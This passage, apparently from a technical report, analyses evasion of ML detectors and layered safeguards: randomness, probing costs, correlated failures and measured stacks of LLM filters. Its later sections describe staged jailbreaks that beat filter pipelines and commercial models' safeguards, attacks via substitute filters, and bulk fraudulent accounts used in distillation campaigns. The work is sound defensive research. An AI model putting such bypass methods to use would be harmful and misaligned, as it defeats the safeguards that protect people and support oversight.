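A spammer who didn't know the random draw lost nearly half of the gain from adapting. Biggio and colleagues explain that an uncertain attacker undervalues changes that would have worked and overvalues changes that won't. But the experiment lowered scores directly instead of rewriting emails, and the spammer committed to one version of each message. *Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks* (Yang, 2018) also reports that adding randomness both when training a detector and when using it improved robustness on spam and intrusion data.

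Real attackers can usually try again. If a disguise passes with probability p each time, the chance that at least one of N copies gets through is

1 − (1 − p)^N

In the toy example, the disguise that leaves only A gets through half the time, so an attacker who sends it ten times has a 99.9% chance of getting through at least once. If resending is free, the cost of evasion returns to 4. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, call this the "Nag Factor", after children who keep asking until a parent gives in. A fixed detector with the same average error rate is safer against such an attacker, because resending the same input always gives the same result.

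The owner could choose the weights at random once a day instead of once per input, but then they stay the same all day and the attacker can probe them. The owner could instead use a secret function of the text to choose the weights, so that the same input always gets the same answer. But the attacker would then get another random choice of weights by changing as little as a comma.

Lucas and colleagues also tested whether three random image defences depended on their randomness. They fixed the random numbers in each and attacked both versions. Two were about as robust as before. The robustness of the third, a diffusion purifier, fell from 88% to 67%, though alternating between three fixed noise patterns restored it to 88%. That gap may partly reflect a weak attack, since later attacks on diffusion purifiers found much lower robustness than their designers had. An attack that averages over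 the noise can also remove much of the apparent benefit of randomness, as Athalye and colleagues showed with random resizing.

### Retuning against an attacker who also adapts

Changing the weights in response to attacks at least uses information about what attackers do. In *An Evasion and Counter-Evasion Study in Malicious Websites Detection*, Xu, Zhan and colleagues (2014) let both the attacker and the detector adapt. They collected websites for 40 days and trained a decision tree, which sorts inputs by a series of yes-or-no questions, on 124 features such as the length of a page's address and the number of scripts. The attacker knew the tree and had two methods. One changed the features tested just before the final classification. The other searched for the path through the tree to a "harmless" label that needed the fewest changes.

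The defender ran the same kinds of attack in advance and trained eight more trees on the results. The new detector flagged a site if the original tree did, or if a majority of all nine trees did. The table covers three ways of building up the simulated attacks over several rounds. In each case, the attacker and defender used the same method.

| Detector and attacker | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
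|---|---|---|
| Original tree, no adaptation | 0.79% | 0.14% |
| Original tree, attacker adapts | 87.6% and 89.1% | not reported |
| Nine trees, no adaptation | 0.2–0.6% | 0.2–0.9% |
| Nine trees, defender guessed the method | 4–23% | 2–6% |
| Nine trees, defender guessed wrongly | 48–81% | 4–14% |

Defenders did well when they prepared for the method the attacker used. They did best when each round drew on all the earlier ones, missing about 4% of malicious sites, and this rose only to between 8% and 10% when the attacker adapted for nine rounds. But a defender who had prepared for the other method still missed about half the malicious sites or more after a single round. Floris and colleagues' retrained firewall had the advantage of facing the same attack program in training and in testing.

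Xu and colleagues report several times more false alarms under attack. This is puzzling because the attacker left harmless sites alone, so the same nine trees should have flagged the same share of them with or without an attack. They also changed lists of features instead of building working websites, although they ruled out changes that would have disabled an attack, such as removing every script from one that needed a script.

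### Anticipating the attacker

Hu, Chen and Zhu (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Neyman-Pearson Detection to Combat Strategic Evasion*, worked out mathematically what a detector gains by expecting evasion. Their "passive" detector knows how often attackers and ordinary users send each kind of message, and flags those that are much more typical of attackers. An attacker who knows this alters the messages to minimise

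detection rate + λ × distortion

where distortion measures how far the altered messages depart from the attacker's usual ones, and λ is what each unit of distortion costs. The attacker's best response is to multiply the frequency of every flagged kind of message by e^(−1/λ), then scale all the frequencies up by the same proportion so that they add up to 100% again. If the detector caught a share D of unaltered attacks, it now catches

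D × e^(−1/λ) / (D × e^(−1/λ) + 1 − D)

For a detector that used to catch 90%, this gives:

| Cost of distortion, λ | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 77% |
| 0.5 | 55% |
| 0.2 | 6% |
| 0.1 | 0.04% |

As λ approaches zero, so does the detection rate.

The "proactive" detector calculates how an attacker would have altered the messages and classifies each one accordingly. Hu and colleagues tested it on simulated network traffic from 1998, using failed log-ins as the only signal. It did better than the passive detector but worse than a detector facing no evasion. When either detector had many messages from the same user, its detection rate rose towards 100%, because even disguised attackers still differed slightly from ordinary users.

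This advantage disappears when disguise is free. The proactive detector flags a message only if attackers would send it more than β times as often as ordinary users, where

β = (share of ordinary users / share of attackers) × (1/α − 1)

and α is the highest acceptable chance that a flagged user is innocent. Hu and colleagues prove that if λ is zero and β is at least 1, the proactive detector flags nothing either. With one attacker per hundred users and α set at 10%, β is 891. It falls below 1 only if attackers outnumber ordinary users or the operator tolerates being wrong about most of the people it flags. On an ordinary site, then, anticipating the attacker helps only if the signals cost something to change.

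### What limits on probing cost an attacker

Rate limits and bans leave the detector as it is but make searching it more expensive. Floris and colleagues' search program could use up to 2,000 queries per attack. Suppose an attacker needs all 2,000 against a live site, and the detector blocks 80% of them. If the site bans an account after b blocked inputs, and a new account costs a dollars, the search costs

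(2,000 × 0.8 / b) × a

Opening an account commonly requires a code sent to a phone. Throwaway numbers that receive such codes typically cost less than 30 US cents, according to The Star's *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025). *Cheap online fake accounts make misinformation a ‘thriving underground market’, study finds* (Min, 2025) gives a lowest price of 8 cents. The table uses 30 cents, except in the last row, where a hypothetical identity check raises the price to $20.

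| Limit | Accounts needed | Cost of accounts | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, at 10 queries a second | 1 | $0.30 | 3 minutes |
| 50 queries an hour per account | 1 | $0.30 | 40 hours |
| The same, with the work shared out | 20 | $6 | 2 hours |
| Ban after 10 blocks | 160 | $48 | almost none |
| Ban after 1 block | 1,600 | $480 | almost none |
| Ban after 10 blocks, $20 accounts | 160 | $3,200 | almost none |

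An account that is banned after about twelve queries never reaches the limit of 50 an hour, so the limit adds nothing to the ban, and the attacker needs more accounts rather than more time. Raising the price of an account helps much more than the hourly limit does. University of Cambridge researchers who track these prices found that verification is expensive in Japan and Australia because SIM cards are expensive and rules require photo identification.

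Strict bans also catch harmless users. At a false alarm rate of 0.5% per input, banning users after one block would remove 39% of the harmless ones by their hundredth input.

Determined attackers buy accounts in bulk. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, an average of nearly 700 per account. New accounts replaced banned ones, and one network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, mixing its copying queries with unrelated customers' requests. The aim was to copy Claude's abilities rather than evade a filter, but a 2,000-query search would need only a tiny fraction of that traffic.

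Anthropic traced these campaigns through patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods, synchronised timing and thousands of variations on one prompt. An operator could use similar patterns to spot an attacker probing a detector. An attacker looking for the toy detector's threshold sends one version after another that scores 6 or 7, which harmless users seldom do. An alarm on repeated near misses would catch this, even across different accounts if it also compared the versions' content. The operator can send the alarm to an analyst without telling the sender, so the attacker gets no new feedback.

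Limits on probing don't affect an attacker who practises elsewhere. *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (2026) assumes an attacker who trains a substitute on public data and never queries the target. These limits therefore help most when the filter is also secret and unlike anything the attacker can download. Even then, a better search needs fewer queries. The language-model search that Nasr and colleagues ran against four prompt filters needed a median of 21 to 46 queries to succeed, although it had access to the filters' scores. At ten blocks per account, 46 queries would take four accounts, which would cost $1.20.

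### How AI agents change the cost of adapting

The table leaves out the attacker's labour, which used to be the largest expense. Winners of the 2011 ModSecurity contest spent an average of 72 hours on their attacks. At $50 an hour, that would be $3,600, more than the accounts cost under any of the limits above. An AI agent's attempt to break a published image defence in the first AutoAdvExBench tests cost less than $4. The prices aren't directly comparable, because web firewalls are a different problem. But if an agent can do similar work on a firewall for a few dollars, accounts become the main expense, and limits on probing matter more than they did when most of the expense was an expert's time.

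Automation also shortens the time a change protects the defender. When Anthropic released a new model during one of the copying campaigns, the company running the campaign redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. If a filter changed once a month, an attacker that adapted as quickly would have about 29 days to exploit each version.

People who write rules can use agents too, and a language model can draft a rule in seconds, but checking the rule against harmless traffic often takes longer. SpamAssassin's nightly refit, for example, stops if it has fewer than 100,000 legitimate messages to test on, and agents can't collect those messages faster than real users send them. Attackers don't need to make this check, because a failed attempt only uses up a query and false alarms don't harm them.

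Defenders may gain more by having agents attack the detector before each release, as Xu and colleagues did with their two programs. Their defender failed mainly by preparing for the wrong attack method. An agent that tried dozens of methods would be less likely to miss the one a real attacker uses.

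## When independent checks multiply protection

An operator who can't make one check strong enough can put a second one behind it. If each check misses 10% of attacks, and the second still misses only 10% of the attacks that get past the first, together they miss 1%. Engineers call this defence in depth. The checks together form a stack, and each one is a layer.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, describe James Reason's popular "Swiss cheese" model of this idea. Each layer of protection is a slice with holes, and an accident happens only when the holes in every slice line up. They calculate that if ten layers each failed one time in ten, and their failures were independent, all ten would fail together once in ten billion times. If the same conditions defeated every layer, all ten would fail together one time in ten, the same rate as a single layer.

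### The joint miss rate

Suppose two layers miss shares p₁ and p₂ of all attacks. The share that both miss is

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + φ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term, the product of the two miss rates, is how often both layers would miss if their misses were independent. The error correlation φ (phi) is 0 if the two layers' misses have no association and 1 if they are identical. The formula is exact for any pair of layers because it only restates the definition of a correlation. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) write the joint failure rate of two programs as the product plus a covariance in *Modelling software design diversity*, and φ is that covariance divided by the square root above.

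For two layers that each miss 10%, the square root term is 0.09. If φ is 0.43, the probability that both miss is 0.01 + 0.43 × 0.09 = 0.0487, or about 4.9%.

| φ | Joint miss rate, layers at 10% | Joint miss rate, layers at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 0.11% |
| 0.43 | 4.9% | 0.44% |
| 0.8 | 8.2% | 0.80% |
| 1 | 10% | 1% |

At a correlation of 0.43, the second layer still cuts the miss rate roughly in half. Of 1,000 attacks, the first layer misses 100 and the second stops 51 of those, but an operator who assumed independence would have expected it to stop 90. That assumption understates the joint miss rate by a factor of about five when each layer misses 10% of attacks, and the factor grows as the layers improve, reaching 44 when each misses 1%.

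A low φ can also be misleading. Suppose one layer misses 10% of attacks, the other misses 1%, and the first layer misses everything the second does. The first layer then adds nothing to the stack, yet φ is only 0.30, the highest value those two miss rates allow. Counting how many of one layer's misses the other layer catches is safer.

### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

The best-known evidence that separately built systems fail together comes from software engineering. In N-version programming, several people write the same program without consulting each other, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. Its supporters assumed that different programmers would make different mistakes.

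Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. To be accepted, each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. The sets differed so that testing would not remove the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared their answers with those of another, heavily tested program.

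Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. If programs with those failure rates had failed independently, two or more would be expected to fail together on about 126 of the million inputs. This happened on 1,255 inputs, and on two of them eight programs failed together. One program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and one from Irvine failed on all of the same inputs. If those two programs had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been less than one.

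About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. Four programmers, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because the computer rounds numbers. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification for any of the shared faults. The programmers had also given similar answers when asked which parts of the problem were hardest.

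Knight and Leveson suggest another possible explanation, that testing removes individual mistakes and leaves the shared ones. The same could easily happen to filters. If two companies tune their products on the same public collection of attacks, both will fix the misses it exposes, and both may keep missing attacks it lacks. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, give further examples from language-model safeguards. An input that fools one model is likely to fool a judge from the same model family, and if an input filter can't parse Telugu written in Latin letters, an output filter probably can't either.

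The experiment used students and a single small problem, and Knight and Leveson said the result might not extend to other programs. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* the two researchers accused them of misdescribing it. According to *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), a later partial replication on a different problem also failed to find independence.

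Redundancy can still help. Littlewood and colleagues report that when Knight and Leveson's programs voted in groups of three, the groups were on average ten times as reliable as single programs. But the groups varied a great deal, and some were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

### Attacks that are hard for every layer

A year before that paper appeared in a journal, Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had shown mathematically why independent work does not produce independent failures. They wrote about programs and inputs, but the same argument applies to layers and attacks. Let θ(x) be the chance that a layer, picked at random from all those that people might build, misses attack x. For two layers picked separately,

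joint miss rate = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The variance measures how much difficulty differs from one attack to another. It can't be negative, and it is zero only if every attack is equally hard to catch. Otherwise, when one layer misses an attack, that attack is probably a hard one, so the other layer is more likely to miss it too.

For example, suppose that 10% of attacks are hard, that each of two layers misses 69% of the hard attacks and 3.4% of the rest, and that the layers fail independently within each group. Each layer then misses about 10% of attacks overall, but both miss 4.9%, the same as with a φ of 0.43. Nearly all the attacks that both miss are hard ones.

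More layers of the same kind help less than the first two did:

| Number of layers | Joint miss rate if independent | Joint miss rate with hard attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 4.9% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 3.3% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 2.3% |
| 10 | one in ten billion | one in 400 |

After two layers, almost everything left is hard, so each further layer removes only about 31% of it.

In Eckhardt and Lee's example, programs failed twice in 10,000 runs on average. A majority vote needed 17 of them to get its failure rate below one in a billion, but five would have been enough if the programs had failed independently. They also found that if most programmers get certain inputs wrong, adding programs can make the vote less reliable. A stack in which any layer can block an attack avoids that problem, because adding a layer can never increase the share of attacks that all the layers miss.

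They also doubted that a single correlation figure could describe how a group of programs fails together. Suppose three layers each miss 10 attacks out of 100, and each pair shares exactly one miss, so φ is 0 for every pair. If all three pairs miss the same attack, the stack misses 1% of attacks, ten times the 0.1% predicted by multiplying the three miss rates. If each pair misses a different attack, the stack misses none.

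### Layers with different weaknesses

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that everyone draws on the same pool of methods. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped that assumption. If people build two layers by deliberately different methods, each method has its own pattern of difficulty, θ₁ and θ₂, and the variance in the formula becomes a covariance:

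joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + covariance of θ₁ and θ₂

If the attacks that are hard for one method to detect tend to be easy for the other, the covariance between the two difficulties is negative, and the stack misses fewer attacks than it would if the methods failed independently.

Suppose that half of all attacks are in plain English and half are encoded, and that the layers fail independently within each type.

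| Attack type | First layer misses | Second layer misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain English | 2% | 18% | 0.36% |
| Encoded | 18% | 2% | 0.36% |
| Both types together | 10% | 10% | 0.36% |

The joint miss rate is about a third of the 1% that the product predicts.

Littlewood and colleagues weren't sure how often anyone could achieve this in practice. The correlation was positive in Knight and Leveson's data and negative in data from an experiment with deliberately planted errors, though they call the second case "rather a contrived one". They do think that different methods will nearly always have somewhat different weaknesses, so using two equally good methods should lead to fewer joint failures than using one method twice.

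Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, applied these models to intrusion detectors. Some security engineers object to using probability for deliberate attacks, but Littlewood and Strigini argue that it describes the system owner's uncertainty about which attack will come next. They expected each detector to fail more often than a well-tested program, because detection methods have limits as well as bugs. But a designer can often see which signals each detector relies on and so guess which attacks it will miss.

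The two best detectors therefore don't necessarily make the best pair. Suppose two detectors each miss 10% of attacks, and their misses are correlated with a φ of 0.43. Together they miss 4.9%. Replacing the second with a detector that misses 30%, but independently of the first, lowers the joint miss rate to 3%. Independence can't make up for a detector that is too weak, though. If the replacement missed 60%, the pair would miss 6%, which is worse than the original 4.9%.

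Littlewood and Strigini therefore advise measuring detectors separately on each type of attack. These measurements also give an upper limit on the joint miss rate without assuming independence, because a pair can never miss more of a given type than its better detector does. In the table above, the better layer misses 2% of each type, so the stack can't miss more than 2% overall, even if the layers' misses within each type overlap completely.

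Attackers also control the mix of attacks, which can make an average miss rate worthless. If every attacker switched to encoded attacks, the first layer's miss rate would rise from 10% to 18%, but the two layers together would still miss only 0.36%. In the earlier example, where both layers tended to miss the same hard attacks, switching to those attacks would raise the joint miss rate from 4.9% to 48%.

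### What a search does to the product

Besides choosing a type of attack, an adaptive attacker can search for one input that every layer misses. If the layers are fixed, that input keeps working once it is found. So far, the miss rate has meant the share of a given collection of attacks that gets through, but this attacker doesn't draw from that collection. A joint miss rate of one in a million therefore gives some indication of how long the search might take, but very little of how many attacks will get through afterwards.

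The time an attacker needs to get past every layer depends on the miss rates, on whether the attacker can see which layer blocked each attempt, and on whether a change that beats one layer still works after the attacker changes something else to beat the next. Suppose both conditions hold for three layers, and 1 in 100 candidate changes to an attack gets past any given layer. The attacker needs about 100 tries to get past the first layer, keeps that change, and needs about 100 more for each of the other two, for a total of about 300.

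If the attacker sees only that the stack blocked the input, there is no partial success to keep. A candidate has to beat all three layers at once, which happens once in 100 × 100 × 100 tries, or one in a million. The same is true if the attacker can see which layer blocked the input but every change that beats one layer undoes the change that beat another. In general, if a share q of candidates passes each of N layers,

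tries when solutions combine and the attacker sees which layer blocked = N / q

tries otherwise = 1 / qᴺ

A fourth layer raises the first figure from 300 to 400 and the second from one million to 100 million.

Littlewood and Strigini apply the same arithmetic to duplicated servers. If each of N servers has its own password, an attacker has to do N times the work, because a correct guess for one server stays correct while the attacker works on the next. If all the servers share a software flaw, attacking the rest after the first takes hardly any extra work.

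The figure of a million also depends on independence. If one candidate in 100 passes the first layer, half of those pass the second, and half of those pass the third, then one in 400 passes all three. An attacker who can't tell which layer blocked a candidate then needs only about 400 tries. The image detectors that He and colleagues combined had this weakness, because pictures made to evade one often evaded the others.

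An operator can hide which layer blocked an input by giving the same refusal every time, but response times can still reveal it if the layers run in order and stop at the first alarm. To prevent that, the operator has to run every layer on every input, which loses the compute savings of a two-stage system like Anthropic's. Hiding which layer blocked an input doesn't help much against an attacker who has copies of the layers. If two of the three layers are public downloads, the attacker can learn to evade those two offline and needs only about 100 tries against the live system for the third.

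Choosing layers that an attacker can't easily evade together is harder but more useful. If one layer checks a sender's address, another the wording of a message and a third its attachment, an attacker can usually fix each without disturbing the others. A word list and a perplexity threshold are harder to evade together, because scrambling a message to hide forbidden words also makes the text improbable. Littlewood and Strigini recommend "tailored diversity", in which each layer is especially strong against the attacks most likely to get through the others. With an adaptive attacker, those are the attacks disguised to beat the other layers, so the designer has to produce such disguises and test the next layer on them. The perplexity threshold would soon fail that test, since Zhan and colleagues found added text readable enough to get past the threshold.

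### One score or several layers

Adding a signal to a hand-weighted score differs from adding a layer because signals in a score can make up for each other. That is how an attack gets past the toy detector while A still fires. An attack that fails one layer of a stack can't make up for it by easily passing another.

If each of the toy detector's four signals could block an input by itself, an attacker would have to remove all four. That would take an effort of 8, twice what the easiest evasion takes now. An attack that needed even one of the signals to work would never get through. But many harmless inputs contain at least one signal, so false alarms would rise from 0.5% to 10% under the invented traffic figures used earlier.

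The two designs also behave differently when an attacker searches for an input that gets through, but what the attacker can see matters as much as the design. If a stack reports which layer blocked an input, the attacker can track progress much as they could against a detector that reports its score. Anthropic's final classifier adds a probe's score to a second classifier's, so it counts as a single layer by this definition, and multiplying the two parts' miss rates makes no sense.

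Darapaneni and colleagues show how little a layer contributes when it doesn't inspect the part of the input that carries the attack. In their model, which uses assumed rather than measured rates, the language model alone lets through 80% of prompt injections hidden in retrieved documents. A filter on the user's message lowers that rate only to 76%, because it never reads the documents. A filter on the output lowers it to 42%. Only a separate model that reads the untrusted text but cannot act on it lowers the rate to about 4%.

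### False alarms accumulate

Since any layer can block an input, a harmless input has to pass them all. If n layers each block a share f of harmless inputs, and their false alarms are independent, the stack blocks

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

| Layers, each with 1% false alarms | Harmless inputs blocked |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 2 | 2.0% |
| 3 | 3.0% |
| 7 | 6.8% |
| 10 | 9.6% |

Seven layers that each block 1% of ordinary users' inputs therefore block almost 7% together. To keep the total at 1%, the operator would have to raise each layer's threshold until it blocked only about 0.14%, which would raise its miss rate. The operator has to multiply the miss rates at these higher thresholds, not the ones that each layer's designers reported when it ran alone.

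The total false-alarm rate is lower when the layers' false alarms are correlated. If all seven layers flagged exactly the same harmless inputs, the total would stay at 1%. Adding a nearly identical filter therefore causes few extra false alarms but adds little protection, while adding one that works very differently is likely to increase both.

A fair evaluation of a new layer compares it with other changes that add the same number of false alarms. For example, lowering the toy detector's threshold to 5 stops every static attack and raises the false alarm rate by 2.5 percentage points. A second layer that raised the rate by the same amount could do no better against those attacks, so it would be worth choosing only if it made evasion harder for an adaptive attacker than the lower threshold does.

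## Measured stacks of language-model safeguards

Three recent studies measured stacks of safeguards instead of calculating what they should achieve. McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025), in *STACK*, attacked a language model that had an input filter and an output filter, but did not measure how often both filters missed the same attacks. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) measures how much the misses of seven layers overlap and reports an attack on all seven together, but only on small models. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) is the only one of the three that includes hand-written rules, but nobody in that study tried to evade them.

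### A pipeline that ordinary attacks could not beat

McKenzie and colleagues guarded Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters. An input filter read each request, and an output filter read each answer without seeing the request. An attack had to get past three layers: the two filters and the model's own refusals. As filters, the researchers tried four purpose-built safety classifiers and two general-purpose models, Gemma 2 and Qwen3, which they gave instructions and a few examples for recognising dangerous text.

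They tested each pipeline on ClearHarm, a set of plainly harmful requests about weapons, using three published attacks that do not adapt to filters. PAP rephrases a request using persuasion techniques, ReNeLLM rewrites it and places it inside another task, and Best-of-N randomly changes its spelling and capitalization. Each attack had many tries at every request and needed only one to succeed. The table shows attack success rates for five of the six filters.

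| Filter | PAP | ReNeLLM | Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% | 62% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 84% | 28% | 4% |
| WildGuard | 64% | 100% | 4% |
| ShieldGemma | 13% | 1% | 1% |
| Qwen3 with instructions | 1% | 9% | 0% |
| Gemma 2 with instructions | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The Gemma 2 pipeline blocked every attack in this test, so a tester who cared mainly about weapons could have stopped here and reported a perfect result. Gemma 2 even did better than ShieldGemma, which Google had trained from the same model specifically to recognise harmful text. But on a broader set of harmful requests, many of which also have innocent uses, PAP got past the Gemma 2 pipeline 12% of the time.

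### Attacking one part at a time

McKenzie and colleagues then designed an attack for pipelines like this one. It uses PAP to get the model to answer. A search program then looks for text that makes the input filter pass any request it accompanies, and then for more text that makes the output filter pass the answers. The attacker can reach the output filter only through what the model writes, so the second search must also go through the model. At each stage, the attacker sees whether the pipeline blocked the attempt and which part blocked it, but no scores.

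The researchers assembled four complete attacks in this way, and the best one succeeded on 71% of the ClearHarm requests. Removing the filters raised its success rate only a little, so the filters themselves blocked very little. PAP alone had succeeded on 99% of requests against the unfiltered model. Most of the drop from 99% to 71% came from the working-attack constraint, because the extra text distracted the model from the question.

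The attack relied on seeing which part blocked each attempt, which made the effort for the two filters add up instead of multiplying.

The search still needed about 260,000 tests in one run against the input filter, because it compared 16 candidate texts on 16 requests in each of 1,024 rounds. The researchers made 20 runs. The whole attack cost about $1,000 in rented computing, not counting earlier experiments with the settings. It would be conspicuous against a live service. If the service blocked half the tests in one run and banned each account after ten blocks, the attacker would need about 13,000 accounts, which would cost $3,900 at 30 cents each.

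McKenzie and colleagues set the thresholds to favour the defender, so lax thresholds do not explain the 71%. The two filters together refused 15% of harmless requests, in a collection that included questions models often refuse by mistake. The researchers call this rate impractically high. Thresholds practical enough for an operator to use would have let more attacks through.

### When the attacker cannot see which part blocked

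In another version of the attack, McKenzie and colleagues assumed that the attacker could not tell which part of the target had blocked an attempt. They built a substitute pipeline from Qwen3 filters with simpler instructions, developed the two pieces of text there, where they could see all the scores, and then used them on the Gemma 2 pipeline. The attack succeeded on 33% of requests. It took about $30 of computing and only 40 queries to the target per request, so an operator would be much less likely to notice it.

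The 33% slightly overstates what an outsider could achieve with so little effort. To save time, the researchers picked the best texts by trying them on the target's individual filters. An outsider would have to test combinations on the whole pipeline, and ten candidates for each filter make 100 combinations. This version of the attack would also fail against an output filter that checks the answer while the model is still writing it, as Anthropic's does.

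To stop the staged attack, McKenzie and colleagues recommend running every request through all the stages and giving the same refusal whichever stage blocks it. The guarded model could write the refusal even when a filter blocked the request. To counter attacks developed on a substitute, they recommend not publicly releasing the filters or closely related ones, and training the filters on private data so that they differ from anything an attacker can download.

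Uniform refusals slow an attacker's search for a jailbreak but do not end it. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated attack that developed universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. The attack's only feedback was whether the classifier flagged each attempt.

McKenzie and colleagues also bypassed the safeguards of two commercial models from 2025, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, by attacking one part at a time. Their method for Opus 4 got answers to 79% of 100 questions about biological weapons. Automated search alone failed on Opus 4 because the input filter blocked every candidate, leaving the search nothing to improve on. It worked only after the researchers found a partial weakness by hand. They add that so many harmful queries would have got their account banned if Anthropic had not approved the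 tests. Both companies later fixed some of the weaknesses. FAR.AI, the research organisation that led the study, has since published the *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which tests the safeguards of newer models.

Anthropic has also moved away from the design that McKenzie and colleagues copied. McKenzie and colleagues deliberately hid the request from their output filter so that text that fooled the input filter could not fool the output filter too. Cunningham and colleagues switched to the exchange classifier because attackers had exploited that separation. They report 2.2 times fewer high-risk bypasses per attempt, but this is weak evidence because testers found only two bypasses of the new classifier. At the older system's rate, they would have found two or fewer about a fifth of the time. Still, one good filter that sees the whole exchange may protect better than two that each see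 half of it.

### Three ways to measure overlap

An operator choosing layers needs to know which ones fail together. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that people ask this question in three forms and often confuse them. One can attack each layer separately and check whether the same harmful requests get through. One can give every layer the same prompts, word for word, and check whether the layers miss the same ones. The formula for the joint miss rate requires this second form. Or one can attack the whole stack and count the successes.

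They did all three with 100 harmful requests and Vicuna-7B, a small open model that rarely refuses. The main attack was a genetic search, which recombines sentences that frame the request and favours versions that pass the safeguard and make the model likely to comply. They ran it three times per request against each layer, for 300 attempts per layer. They also tried an attack in which a language model reads each reply and rewrites its own prompt. The genetic search typically tested 720 candidates per request, and the rewriting model tested 24.

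| Layer | How it works | Success, genetic search | Success, rewriting model | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 74% | 22% | 8% |
| Likelihood filter | Blocks improbable text | 72% | 24% | 8% |
| Token-anomaly statistic | Looks for unusual tokens | 74% | 24% | 8% |
| Early probe | Reads the model's internal numbers at an early stage | 75% | 21% | 15% |
| Middle probe | Reads them halfway through | 73% | 21% | 26% |
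| Priming prompt | Adds an instruction that encourages refusal | 75% | 7% | 39% |
| Perturbation aggregator | Answers several altered copies of the prompt and follows the majority | 65% | 19% | 20% |
| Guard model | A classifier that checks the prompt and the answer | 3% | 19% | 26% |

A layer's measured strength can depend heavily on the attack. The likelihood filter blocked all 100 prompts that carried an optimised string of tokens, but none of the 100 that the genetic search had written in ordinary sentences. Testing with only one of these attacks would have made the filter look either perfect or useless. Similarly, the middle probe blocked 89% of the harmful requests in their original wording and none of the disguised ones.

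### The control for luck

When Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked the layers separately, the layers appeared to share many weaknesses. Excluding the guard model, which blocked nearly everything, the error correlation φ ranged from 0.49 to 0.65 across the fifteen pairs of layers. An operator who saw these figures might look for more varied layers.

To check this, Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same attack three times against the model with no safeguard and correlated the results of each pair of runs. The average correlation was 0.62. The highest correlation for any pair of layers was 0.026 above that, which is less than the 0.094 by which the three control correlations differed. So two layers had no more vulnerable requests in common than two runs with no safeguard. Most of the overlap would therefore exist whichever layers the operator chose, though the layers are still not independent, since 0.62 is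 far from zero.

The control requires separate random numbers for every search. In an earlier version of the study, searches against different layers shared them. If neither layer affected the search, the program repeated the same search, and the two layers looked alike. The control also requires more than two runs. On a second model, Llama 2, the three control figures were 0.50, 0.24 and 0.17. The first pair of runs alone would have seemed to confirm the result from Vicuna, but the third run showed that the figures varied too much for any comparison.

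Giving every layer the same 800 disguised prompts produced an even more misleading correlation. The likelihood filter and the early probe blocked none of the prompts and passed on whatever the model wrote, so they had a φ of 1, which would normally mean identical blind spots. Four of the seven layers left the model's own answer unchanged on at least 770 prompts. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore recommend always testing the unprotected model on the same prompts to see which layers have any effect.

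An automated grader labelled answers as harmful or not, and it probably missed some harmful ones. One of the researchers relabelled 618 answers, mostly difficult ones, and counted 494 as harmful, compared with 402 under automated grading. Using the human labels raised the success rate by at most six percentage points for any layer and did not change the conclusion about pairs.

### What six weak layers achieve together

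The guard model alone stopped almost as many genetic-search attacks as the full seven-layer stack. Attacks succeeded 9 times in 300 against the guard model and 7 times in 300 against the stack. These successes were too few to show whether the other six layers helped, so Alotaibi and Ahmed also attacked those layers without the guard model.

| How the figure for six layers arises | Attack success |
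|---|---|
| Multiplying the six separate success rates | about 14% |
| Counting requests on which every layer failed separately | 47% |
| Attacking the six layers together | 57% |
| Best single layer, for comparison | 65% |
| No safeguard, for comparison | 74% |

The product is wrong by a factor of four, and correlation is not the main reason. Each layer's success rate already includes attacks that failed because the model itself refused or the search found nothing. Multiplying the six rates counts those failures six times. To count them once, an operator can multiply the unprotected rate by the fraction of it that each layer leaves:

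0.74 × (0.72/0.74) × (0.74/0.74) × (0.75/0.74) × (0.73/0.74) × (0.75/0.74) × (0.65/0.74) = 0.64

This is closer to the measured 57% and errs on the cautious side here. The same mistake is easy to make with published figures, which are usually attack success rates for a layer and a model together.

Luck in the search makes the 47% too low as well. A request counts towards it only if six separate searches all succeeded. Suppose somebody ran the search twice with no safeguard and counted only the requests that both runs broke. With a success rate of 0.74 and a correlation of 0.62, that share would be

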